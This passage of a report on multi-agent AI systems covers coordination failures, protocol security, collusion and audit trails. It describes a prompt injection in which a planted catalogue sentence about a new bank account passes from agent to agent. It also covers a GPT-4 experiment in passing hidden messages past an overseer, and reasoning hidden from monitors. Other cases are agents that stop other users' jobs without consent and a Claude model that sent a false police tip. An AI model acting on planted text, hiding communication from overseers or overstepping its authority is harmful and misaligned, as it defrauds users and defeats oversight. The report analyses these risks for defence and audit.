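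The purchasing agent that never asks what "delivered" means would count among the 6.8 per cent. Withheld information, ignored messages and restarted conversations bring the total to 11.7 per cent. The other failures in the middle row could happen to an agent working alone, so a perfect message standard would leave most of these failures in place. Cemri and colleagues also consider communication protocols often insufficient against misalignment between agents.

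The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old. In such toolkits, one developer typically designs the whole team of agents, so misunderstandings may well be more common between a buyer's agent and a supplier's. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same categories to newer models, but its overall rates are identical to the earlier ones, so they are not an independent replication.

Research from 2026 also suggests that agents need more than a working message channel to cooperate well. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks in which each agent added a different feature to the same program. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25 per cent of tasks, about half the rate of one agent that built both features. Letting the agents exchange messages reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. The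 agents left direct questions unanswered, sent information too late to be useful and broke explicit promises. In *AgentWorld* (2026), GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages per task of the four main models but ranked third in success.

### How small errors add up

An order takes several steps, so agents that are reliable at each step can still fail often. Suppose there are five: finding the supplier, asking for a quote, reading the quote, placing the order and confirming receipt. If each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the probability that all five succeed is:

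0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Nearly one order in four fails. For 95 per cent of orders to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99 per cent of the time.

The result depends on both assumptions. If the failures all fall on the same few difficult orders, 95 per cent of orders still succeed. If a check at each step corrects half of the errors, each step succeeds 97.5 per cent of the time and the whole order succeeds 88 per cent of the time.

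Correcting errors appears to matter a great deal in practice. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 group discussions in which agents reached a wrong answer with 500 that ended correctly. Reasoning errors appeared in 35 per cent of discussions in each group, but failures to recover from an error appeared in 94 per cent of the unsuccessful discussions and 37 per cent of the successful ones. The agents ran on open-weight models, some of them small, and mostly answered exam-style questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to purchasing.

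Pitre and colleagues also found that increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. For the laptop order, this suggests a delivery note would be more useful than another agent's opinion.

A standard could require a correction step before an order becomes binding. The purchasing agent would repeat the total price with tax and the event that triggers payment, and the supplier's agent would confirm both. FIPA's definition of "inform" would have ruled out such a confirmation.

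### Attacks that travel between agents

A prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It can work because a model receives its instructions and outside content together, as one body of text. With several agents, the text can travel:

1. An attacker adds a sentence to a distributor's online catalogue, addressed to any AI that reads it, about a change of bank account.
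2. The supplier's agent reads the catalogue and copies the sentence into its quote.
3. The purchasing agent reads the quote and treats the sentence as an instruction from the supplier.

The supplier's signature on this quote is valid because its agent did send it, and A2A delivers the message correctly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes infectious attacks on networks of agents among its cases.

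A standard could require agents to label text that comes from third parties. This would help an investigator trace the sentence to the catalogue, but a model might still act on it. The company's own harness can protect it more reliably by blocking payments to any account that an employee has not verified through a separate channel.

A simpler attack is for an agent to lie about its skills. An agent that advertises the lowest prices and fastest delivery will attract orders whether or not the claims are true. Anbiaee and colleagues also describe "rug pulls", in which a tool or agent behaves well until others depend on it and then changes its behaviour. A certificate issued when the agent joined would not reveal the change.

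*InterSAGE* cites an attack involving more than 824 malicious skills (add-ons that people install in their agents). It also cites Cisco's finding that 26 per cent of the skills Cisco analysed had security vulnerabilities, though a vulnerability is not proof of bad intent. *InterSAGE* promotes its own remedy, but the attack shows that attackers already use skills to target agents.

Impostors are the attack that a standard can do most about, by making signatures from a known key compulsory instead of optional.

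### How the protocols compare on security

In February 2026 Anbiaee and colleagues compared the security of MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP, using a method based on NIST's general guide to risk assessment. They identified twelve weaknesses, four for each stage of an agent's life: joining a network, operating in it and receiving updates. For each protocol, they scored each weakness from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on how likely an attacker was to exploit it and on how much harm would follow. They multiplied the two scores to get the risk, counting 1 or 2 as low, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high.

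ANP did best at the joining stage because its identifiers let agents prove who they are. A2A came next, followed by MCP and Agora. During operation, overall risk was high for MCP and Agora and moderate for A2A. It was mixed for ANP, because its identity checks are strong but a successful attack could affect several of its layers. All four had medium to high risk at the update stage, partly because none requires agents to renew their credentials after an update.

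These ratings are judgements based on specifications and design documents, because the protocols were too new to have a useful record of incidents. A2A's rating is partly out of date because it relies on material from August 2025, before version 1.0 added signed Agent Cards. Some ratings also depend on the deployment. Anbiaee and colleagues criticise A2A's access tokens as typically too broad, but elsewhere credit narrow tokens with limiting the damage. Both can be true, because A2A lets whoever runs the agent decide how broad the tokens are.

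The only weakness measured was in MCP. A client connected to two servers, one from a legitimate payment company and one from an attacker, and both offered a payment tool with the same name. The measure was how often the client ran the attacker's tool in 100 attempts.

| How the client chose | Wrong tool run |
|---|---|
| First on the list, legitimate server listed first | 0 |
| First on the list, attacker listed first | 100 |
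| Best description, legitimate server's is better | 0 |
| Best description, attacker's is better | 100 |
| Identical descriptions, random choice | 52 |

Most of these results follow from the rules, since a client that always picks the first tool will pick the attacker's if it comes first. The experiment shows that MCP permits this mistake, but not how often real products make it. Anbiaee and colleagues propose tying each tool's identity to its provider with a signature the client can check. A standard could prevent this failure, but the version they tested left prevention to each client.

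### When every agent works as designed

In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other's prices until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook. Hammond and colleagues mention the case as a harmless example of what can happen when automated sellers respond to each other. They sort failures between agents by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

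- **Miscoordination:** the agents have the same goal but choose actions that do not fit together. Two of the company's own agents might both notice the shortage and order 40 laptops each.
- **Conflict:** their goals differ in part, and they reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other.
- **Collusion:** they cooperate where people want them to compete, usually at somebody else's expense.

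Miscoordination overlaps with misunderstanding, but it can happen without any messages. Hammond and colleagues tested it with two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones. American drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance and Indian drivers to the left. The two trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only 2. Agents that faithfully follow rival standards can therefore coordinate worse than agents with no standard.

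The same problem appears in a game that Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave to models from different makers. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and her partner Bob must guess which. They share 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light, which uses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If Bob reads the light correctly with probability *p*, signalling earns an average of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, points. Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5, so the light is better only if *p* is above 0.75. Without an agreed code, *p* is about 0.5 and signalling earns about 0 points on average.

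In one failed round, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "on" would usually mean the cat, while GPT-5.2 called "on means dog" the natural convention. When Hayler and colleagues gave the models a shared statement of general principles for coordination, they consistently removed the wall and earned 5, but an agreed code for the light would have earned 10. For agents that trade regularly, this result favours a standard that defines the terms over general advice to be careful. The advice would still help with terms that nobody has defined yet.

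Better models may reduce miscoordination, as Hammond and colleagues expect, but the evidence is mixed. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), the weakest of eleven models were about half as successful when they had to coordinate, and stronger ones declined less. *CoCoBench* (2026) reports that average success fell from 48.8 per cent with two agents to 43.1 per cent with four, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 held up comparatively well. In the cat and dog game, however, Qwen3-14B chose the safe option far more reliably than the much larger Qwen3-Max.

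### Conflict over shared resources

Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. A company's purchasing agent could do the same by reserving 40 laptops with each of five suppliers and later cancelling four of the reservations. This would suit the company, but other buyers would find the laptops out of stock.

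In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested newer models in situations of this kind. In one, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared one overnight budget for AI use that was too small to cover all their jobs. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible result.

| Model | Separate agents, no messages | Separate agents with messages | One agent for everybody |
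|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7% | 30% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 12% | 32% |

Messages helped a lot but closed less than half of the gap. One problem was that many agents did nothing. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. The problem with the GPT and Qwen agents was that they stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a rule against it would protect individual users but might lower the total.

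Explicit instructions worked better than messages in a second test, where patients' agents tried to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Opus 5 agents succeeded 70.5 per cent of the time without instructions and 95.3 per cent with instructions such as always booking an urgent patient for the same day. A single agent serving everyone succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time. Without instructions, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not send each other messages. But the instructions were specific to the clinic, and Paliskara and colleagues needed different remedies in other settings.

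These experiments resemble colleagues sharing an office budget more than a buyer bargaining with a seller. Rival companies would probably not let one agent handle all their orders, because it would have access to every company's limits. They could more easily accept a standard rule that a reservation expires after an hour or requires a deposit. Either rule would discourage reserving 200 laptops and buying only 40, and a supplier could enforce it without knowing the purchasing agent's goals.

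### Collusion between sellers' agents

The clearest market evidence in Hammond and colleagues' report comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competing stations, and by 9 per cent across all markets with more than one station. Hammond and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the programs had learned to keep prices up. If a laptop supplier normally earns a margin of 100 euros on each machine, a 28 per cent rise in that margin would increase the price of each laptop from 1,200 to 1,228 euros and add 1,120 euros to the order. The new price would still be below the company's limit of 1,250 euros, so the harness would not block the purchase.

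These were pricing programs, not agents built on language models. Few studies had tested language-model agents for collusion when Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025. Newer models can coordinate without being asked to. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), GPT-6 Astra coordinated in 50 of 50 valid runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 40 of 40, but Claude Sonnet 5 in only 2 of 50. A second laboratory found the same split between the two Claude models. This ability is useful in a team but risky among competing sellers, though the experiment does not show that any of these models would fix prices.

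A message standard cannot prevent this kind of collusion, because each quote is valid and the sellers do not need to message each other. The standard might even help them collude, since prices in a common format are easier for competitors to follow. The same format also makes it easier for buyers to compare offers and for a competition authority to spot prices that move together.

Reading the agents' messages would catch only some cases of open collusion. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model without detection by an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3.5.

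### Shared flaws

Connecting agents through one standard also changes how failures spread. Suppose the company asks three suppliers for quotes, and each supplier's agent has a 5 per cent chance of getting the tax wrong. If the errors are independent, all three quotes are wrong with probability 0.05³, or once in 8,000 orders. If the agents share a flaw that makes them fail on the same orders, all three are wrong once in 20 orders. Comparing the quotes would then not reveal the tax error, because they would all agree.

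Agents could share a flaw through a common model, a popular toolkit or the protocol itself. Pitre and colleagues found that teams running one model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more failures to recover from errors, which suggests that similar agents understand each other easily but share blind spots. A common protocol does not require a common model, so a standard can make communication easier without adding shared blind spots of this kind. But it still gives an attacker one design to study instead of 190 custom integrations.

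Combining protocols can create a flaw that none of them has alone, a point that *InterSAGE* takes from earlier work on agent security. The supplier's agent might check through A2A that a customer may change only that customer's orders, then update the warehouse through MCP using the agent's own, broader credential. The warehouse receives no record of which customer made the request, so a cleverly worded message could lead the agent to cancel another customer's reservation even though both protocols worked correctly. To prevent this, the supplier has to carry the customer's limits over from A2A to MCP.

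Shared software also makes repairs faster. When A2A's maintainers added signed Agent Cards, every company using the protocol could adopt the same design, whereas companies with custom integrations would have had to write their own. The company in the example could get some of both advantages by using one protocol and choosing suppliers whose agents run on different models. The Agent Card has no standard field for the model, so the company would have to ask each supplier which one its agent uses.

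## Can anyone reconstruct afterwards what a group of agents did?

When an order between agents goes wrong, someone has to find out which agent made the mistake, because a misread message, a planted instruction and a shared flaw need different fixes. This requires an audit trail, a record from which a third party can reconstruct who did what, when and on whose authority. Each firm's harness can keep such a record for its own agent, but reconstructing events is harder when work passes from one firm to another.

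### Four logs of one order

Suppose the company orders 40 laptops with German keyboards and receives 40 with US keyboards. The supplier had no stock, so its agent bought the laptops from a distributor and asked a delivery firm to collect them. That same morning, the agent also bought 40 laptops with US keyboards for another customer.

| Firm | What its agent's log shows | Numbers it uses |
|---|---|---|
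| Company | It ordered 40 laptops with German keyboards | task-502 |
| Supplier | It bought one lot for each customer and sent the delivery firm two addresses | S-7731, S-7732 |
| Distributor | It loaded the two lots onto two pallets | D-1181, D-1182 |
| Delivery firm | It took one pallet to each address | W-905, W-906 |

The company's auditor starts with task-502. The supplier created both that number and S-7731, so it can link them. Only one lot had German keyboards, which lets the auditor match S-7731 to D-1181. The auditor can't trace the lot any further, because the delivery firm gave the pallets its own numbers and recorded neither the keyboards nor the distributor's numbers. Three explanations fit all four logs: the supplier's agent paired the lots with the wrong addresses, the distributor mislabelled the pallets, or the delivery firm swapped them on the way.

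*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists the difficulty of reconstructing what a group of agents did as a separate threat. In its example, one agent's log records a credit assessment in detail, including the policies the agent applied, but nothing links that log to the records of the next agent, which acts on the result. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call this problem a broken attribution chain. They also give a reason why it may still be rare. Pactum's agents already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but people negotiate for the suppliers, and an auditor can contact them.

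### What a joint trail would need

Most of the information needed for an audit of the laptop order exists somewhere, but no firm has all of it.

| Field | In the laptop order | Who holds it today |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identifier | One number for the order in all four logs | Usually nobody |
| Cause of each step | Which request led to which purchase | Each firm, for steps inside its own systems |
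| Agent and principal | Whose agent sent the addresses | Each firm for its own agent, and its partner if the request was signed |
| Authority | The spending limit, and when the agent last checked it | The company |
| Messages | "German layout" | The two firms at either end |
| Tool calls and results | The supplier's stock check | The firm that runs the harness |
| Software versions | The model and harness in use that morning | The supplier, its platform and the model's provider, each in part |
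| Human approvals | The manager who approved the order | The company |
| Time | When each step happened | Each firm, by its own clock |
| Physical events | Which pallet went onto which lorry | The distributor and the delivery firm |

The authority field needs more detail than a single figure. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its agent spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit during the negotiation because it had meant $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The messages would show an authorised agent placing a valid order. To find the fault, an auditor needs to know when the limit changed and when the agent last checked it.

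### Linking the logs

The simplest way to join the logs is for every firm to record the same identifier. The World Wide Web Consortium has a standard for this called Trace Context, which adds a line to each web request:

```http
traceparent: 00-7d1f0c52a94e4b6e8c3a5f90b2e61d47-3b9ac1e05f7d2468-01
```

The long number identifies the whole order, and every firm passes it on unchanged. The shorter number after it identifies the step that sent this request, so each firm replaces it with a number for its own step. An auditor who collected all the records with the same long number could arrange them into a tree showing which step led to which. In the laptop case, the distributor would also have to print the number on the pallet, and somebody would have to scan it.

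A2A leaves tracing to extensions. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes one called Traceability, in which an agent returns a list of the steps it took, each a call to a tool or another agent. If the second agent also supports the extension, the first agent can include the second's list in its own, which lets the client see the whole workflow. In the example, the company would receive the supplier's steps with the distributor's inside them. The company would also learn which distributor the supplier uses, and might buy from that distributor directly next time.

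aion publishes another A2A extension with the same name that works differently. It sends Trace Context identifiers forward with each request and tells servers not to return trace data in their replies. Engineers are supposed to match the records in a shared logging system. That keeps the supplier's steps out of its replies to the company, but four firms with competing interests are unlikely to have a shared logging system. A supplier that claims to support "traceability" could mean either extension.

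Linked records also need common names for the things they describe. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for recording what software does, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover operations such as creating an agent. These conventions are still marked "Development". Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Firms can use the names now but should record the version, because the names may change.

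### Showing that nobody changed the record

A shared identifier doesn't stop a firm from editing its log. If the supplier's agent paired the lots with the wrong addresses, somebody at the supplier could change the entry afterwards and blame the delivery firm.

A hash chain makes such edits visible. Each entry *e*ᵢ gets a hash *h*ᵢ, which the software calculates from the entry and the previous hash:

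*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

If entry 2 contains the addresses and somebody alters it, *h*₂ no longer matches. Since *h*₃ depends on *h*₂, every later hash fails to match as well. But the supplier holds the whole log and could recalculate all the hashes in a moment, so it has to give the latest hash to somebody else at regular intervals, for instance to the company every evening. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes depositing such evidence on a blockchain. After a deposit, someone else can detect it if the supplier rewrites earlier entries.

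The supplier could still leave an entry out in the first place. The design in *Bounded Agents* (2026) addresses this by writing an entry before each action and blocking the action if the entry cannot be written. Each entry records the action, the principal, the scope of the agent's authority and the version of the policy that allowed it. The resulting trail, which the paper describes as complete, covers only actions that pass through this system, so an employee's phone call to the delivery firm would leave no entry. An entry written beforehand also cannot show whether the action worked, so an auditor needs a second entry for the result.

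Both methods rely on the firm that runs the agent to keep the record. *Hearsay* (2026), which is about who can audit the record that an agent's harness writes, cites a workflow product whose tamper detection is off by default. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects more generally that the party under scrutiny writes its own log, and proposes that the receiving side keep the evidence:

1. The supplier's agent sends the two addresses to the delivery firm's server.
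2. The server signs a receipt of what it received, using its own key.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner of the supplier's agent can read it.
4. It publishes the encrypted receipt in a public log, where the owner can find it.

The supplier could then check what its agent sent, even if the platform running the agent had altered its own records. The company could read the receipt only if the supplier showed it, so the scheme protects an agent's owner better than the owner's customers. Figuera analyses an attacker who controls the agent and its operator, but not a delivery firm that signs a false receipt to hide its own mistake.

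Reid and colleagues combine several of these methods. In their scheme, each firm signs the part of the log that covers its own agents, and a shared identity system joins the parts. They point out that a signature commits the firm to its account but doesn't prove that the recorded action happened. If the supplier's signed log contradicts the delivery firm's, at least one of the firms has signed a false record.

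### Why the agent did it

Suppose the joined logs show that the supplier's agent did pair the lots with the wrong addresses. The messages don't show why, because the agent would have sent the delivery firm the same message whether it had misread a list, followed an outdated note in its memory, or obeyed a sentence that an attacker had planted in a document.

The full input to the model at that step would narrow this down, because it would contain the list, the note or the planted sentence. The model's written reasoning may help too. Reid and colleagues warn that this reasoning isn't always faithful, meaning the text can suggest one plan while the model acts on another. They still count it among the best tools available, partly because a model can solve some tasks only by writing out certain steps. This evidence is also fragile, because agents trained to satisfy a monitor that reads their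 reasoning may learn to hide what the monitor is meant to detect. Reid and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep the monitor's scores out of training.

An auditor can also test whether the old note contributed to the error by restoring the original input and running the step 100 times with the note in memory and 100 times without it. If the agent confuses the addresses 40 times with the note and once without it, the note is very probably a cause. The test requires the same model and harness, and the provider may have since withdrawn the model. It also gives only a probability that the note mattered in the original run.

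Reconstructing what several agents did is harder still, because each agent's reasoning is in a different log. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching a short, human-readable summary to each handover, stating the objective, sender, receiver and task. For the two pallets, a line reading "German keyboards to the company, US keyboards to the other customer" might have let an employee catch the mistake before the lorry left.

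### A gap analysis of five protocols

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined what five specifications provided as of June 2026. Four of them are MCP, A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and ANP. The fifth, ERC-8004, is a draft proposal for public registries of agents on the Ethereum blockchain. The analysis rates each one on six dimensions:

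- **Membership:** rules for admitting, removing and assigning roles to agents.
- **Deliberation:** a structured way to make, challenge and answer arguments.
- **Voting:** a way to combine preferences, with quorums and rounds.
- **Dissent preservation:** a guarantee that minority views stay in the record.
- **Human escalation:** conditions and mechanisms for sending a decision to a person.
- **Audit and replay:** tamper-evident logs from which somebody can reconstruct a decision exactly.

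For each dimension, a protocol scores 2 points if its specification fully supports it, 1 if support is partial and 0 if the specification has nothing relevant, for a maximum of 12. Features that developers could build on top of the protocol don't count.

| Protocol | Human escalation | Audit and replay | Total out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Absent | Partial | 1 |
| A2A | Absent | Absent | 1 |
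| IBM's ACP | Absent | Absent | 2 |
| ANP | Absent | Absent | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Absent | Partial | 2 |

Of the 30 ratings, none is "supported", six are "partial" and 24 are "absent". The ratings are low partly because the dimensions suit a community of agents that makes decisions together. For a buyer and a supplier agreeing on the price of laptops, escalation and audit matter most, and voting is unnecessary.

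Several of Kang and Diponegoro's details fit poorly with the specifications and the protocols' history. They date A2A's transfer to the Linux Foundation to 2026, but the Agentic AI Foundation dates it to June 2025. They treat ACP as a separate, active protocol, although it merged into A2A in August 2025. They also say ACP has message types such as "propose" and "counter", which resemble FIPA's language more than IBM's simple web requests, so its partial mark for deliberation is doubtful.

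The audit ratings look inconsistent. MCP gets partial credit for its sessions and structured replies, but the July 2026 version dropped the sessions. A2A gets no credit, even though its tasks have identifiers, recorded states and timestamps. Kang and Diponegoro say A2A's Traceability extension adds only identifiers for matching records, but Google's description of it includes nested steps. If structured replies earn MCP partial credit, A2A probably deserves it too. One could object that the extension is optional and therefore not part of the protocol.

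The rating for human escalation depends on how broadly one reads the term. Kang and Diponegoro exclude MCP's elicitation feature, which puts questions to users, because it doesn't send decisions to a human authority according to confidence or risk. A2A's AUTH_REQUIRED state can also make a task wait for a person. Neither protocol defines when a person must decide, so neither meets the full definition. But both can involve a person, and by the paper's own criteria, meeting part of the definition should be enough for a "partial" rating.

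These corrections do not change the main finding on audit. No version of the five protocols that the analysis covers requires a tamper-evident log, so none fully supports reconstruction. It is less clear whether a protocol should require one. HTTP has no audit log either, and companies still audit online purchases. The pallet case is a better argument for a common format, because no firm could have repaired the missing link alone.

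Kang and Diponegoro's sample audit record also has a weakness. It protects each entry with an HMAC, a code that the writer and the checker calculate with the same secret key. Anyone who can check the code can therefore forge it, so the supplier and the delivery firm could each accuse the other of inventing an entry. A signature made with a private key avoids this.

### What agent makers disclose

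An auditor also needs to know what records a product keeps, and makers publish little about this. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight pieces of safety information on each of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items.

| Type of product | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|
| Business platforms | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
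| Chat applications | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight. The team found no information on third-party testing for 23 of the 30 products.

Ten products show their users detailed traces of what the agent did, along with its reasoning. Six others show a summary of the reasoning without the detailed tool calls. Twelve offer no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when users reach a limit. For many business platforms, the public documents don't make clear whether a customer can inspect a single run, as the laptop company's auditor would need to.

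These figures measure disclosure at the end of 2025, and a product may keep good logs that its maker has never described publicly. Conversely, a trace on the user's screen is useful at the time, but it becomes evidence only if somebody stores it and can show that nobody has edited it.

### Records that nobody checked in time

Even a complete record of what agents did is of little use until someone looks at it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended, such as submitting forms or getting round restrictions on data. During a test on 18 July, one model sent a false tip through a police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic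 told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator.

Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal impact. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police nevertheless called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The website had kept a record of the tip since July, but the police had no reason to search for it.

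Finding the right record can be slow even inside one company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 test transcripts missed a set that should have been included. In August, staff noticed the missing set, which contained an incident from January, while assembling transcripts for the outside evaluator METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent, and a Claude model reviewed those and found no further cases of similar severity.

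Anthropic had access to all of these transcripts, but the four firms in the laptop order would each have to search their own, and none would start until somebody complained. An automatic alert would be faster. If the delivery firm's scanner checked the serial numbers on each pallet against the order, it could report the wrong keyboards before the lorry left.

### Logging duties and responsibility

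The logging duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, which can include agents. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law requires otherwise.

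The European Commission's start date for high-risk systems is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Buying office laptops is not on the list, so the Act would not require any of the four firms to log this order.

The logging duties fit chains of agents poorly even where they apply. Suppose one firm's agent assesses an applicant's income, a second firm's agent calculates a credit score from that, and a bank's agent refuses the loan. Each firm could keep its logs for six months and comply, but Article 12 doesn't require a shared identifier, so an investigator might be unable to connect the three records.

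Responsibility is also harder to assign when several firms supply parts of one system. *Mind the Gap* argues that the Act's split between provider and deployer breaks down if a company takes someone else's open model, builds a loop around it and connects it to a live database. This slightly overstates the problem, because Article 25 treats a company as the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The article also requires written agreements with component suppliers. It helps less when nobody modifies anything and the harm comes from how separate systems interact.

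In ordinary trade, contracts often make a joint trail unnecessary. The company bought its laptops from the supplier, so the supplier normally has to replace them, whichever firm mixed up the pallets. The supplier can then claim against the distributor or the delivery firm under its own contract with them. Each firm needs good evidence only about its direct partners. A joint trail is more useful when the person harmed has no contract with anyone in the chain, like the loan applicant, or when investigators want to prevent the same failure elsewhere.

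### Secrets, privacy and cost

Detailed logs also create risks. The supplier's log contains its purchase prices and its other customers' addresses, and the company's log contains its 50,000-euro limit. Either log may contain employees' names and messages, which European data protection law does not let firms keep longer than they need.

That law seems to conflict with a log that nobody may alter. One solution is to put only the hash of each entry in the chain and store the text separately, where the firm can delete it. But even after the text is deleted, someone could recover a predictable entry from a plain hash by guessing. If an entry consisted only of a unit price between 800 and 1,250 euros, a computer could try all of the about 45,000 possible amounts, to the cent, almost instantly. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random value to each entry before calculating the hash, and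 deleting that value along with the text.

Logs need little storage if they save only the new text from each turn. Saving every request to the model in full takes much more, because each request repeats the conversation so far. With 60 turns that each add 500 tokens, the full requests would take up 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 60), or 915,000 tokens, while the new text alone takes up 30,000. People's time is more limited than storage. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and sending people only the actions that are risky, unusual or hard to reverse.

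Nor do firms have to open their logs to one another. Reid and colleagues would not demand that every partner be fully inspectable, and they favour shared monitoring that combines data from all the participants. For a single dispute, the four firms could give an independent auditor limited access:

1. Each evening, every firm combines the hashes of that day's entries into one value and sends it to the other three.
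2. When the wrong keyboards arrive, the auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and asks each firm for the entries with this order's identifier.
3. Each firm supplies those entries, with proof that they were in its log on the day.
4. The auditor reports which step went wrong and keeps the prices and other customers' details confidential.

The proof in the third step can be short if the firm arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree, the structure behind Figuera's public log. To build the tree, the firm combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of *n* entries then takes about log₂ *n* hashes. For a million entries that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each, and the auditor learns nothing about the other entries.

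A firm could still withhold an embarrassing entry. The auditor can check messages between firms against the other firm's records. For example, the delivery firm should have a record of every address that the supplier's agent sent. A tool call inside one firm leaves no second record to check, unless the tool belongs to someone else who logs its use.

The four firms can test whether any of this works before a dispute arises. Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a sample of finished jobs and asking them to reconstruct what happened, then measuring how accurate they were, how long they took and which handovers they missed. The firms could do this with a test order for one laptop.
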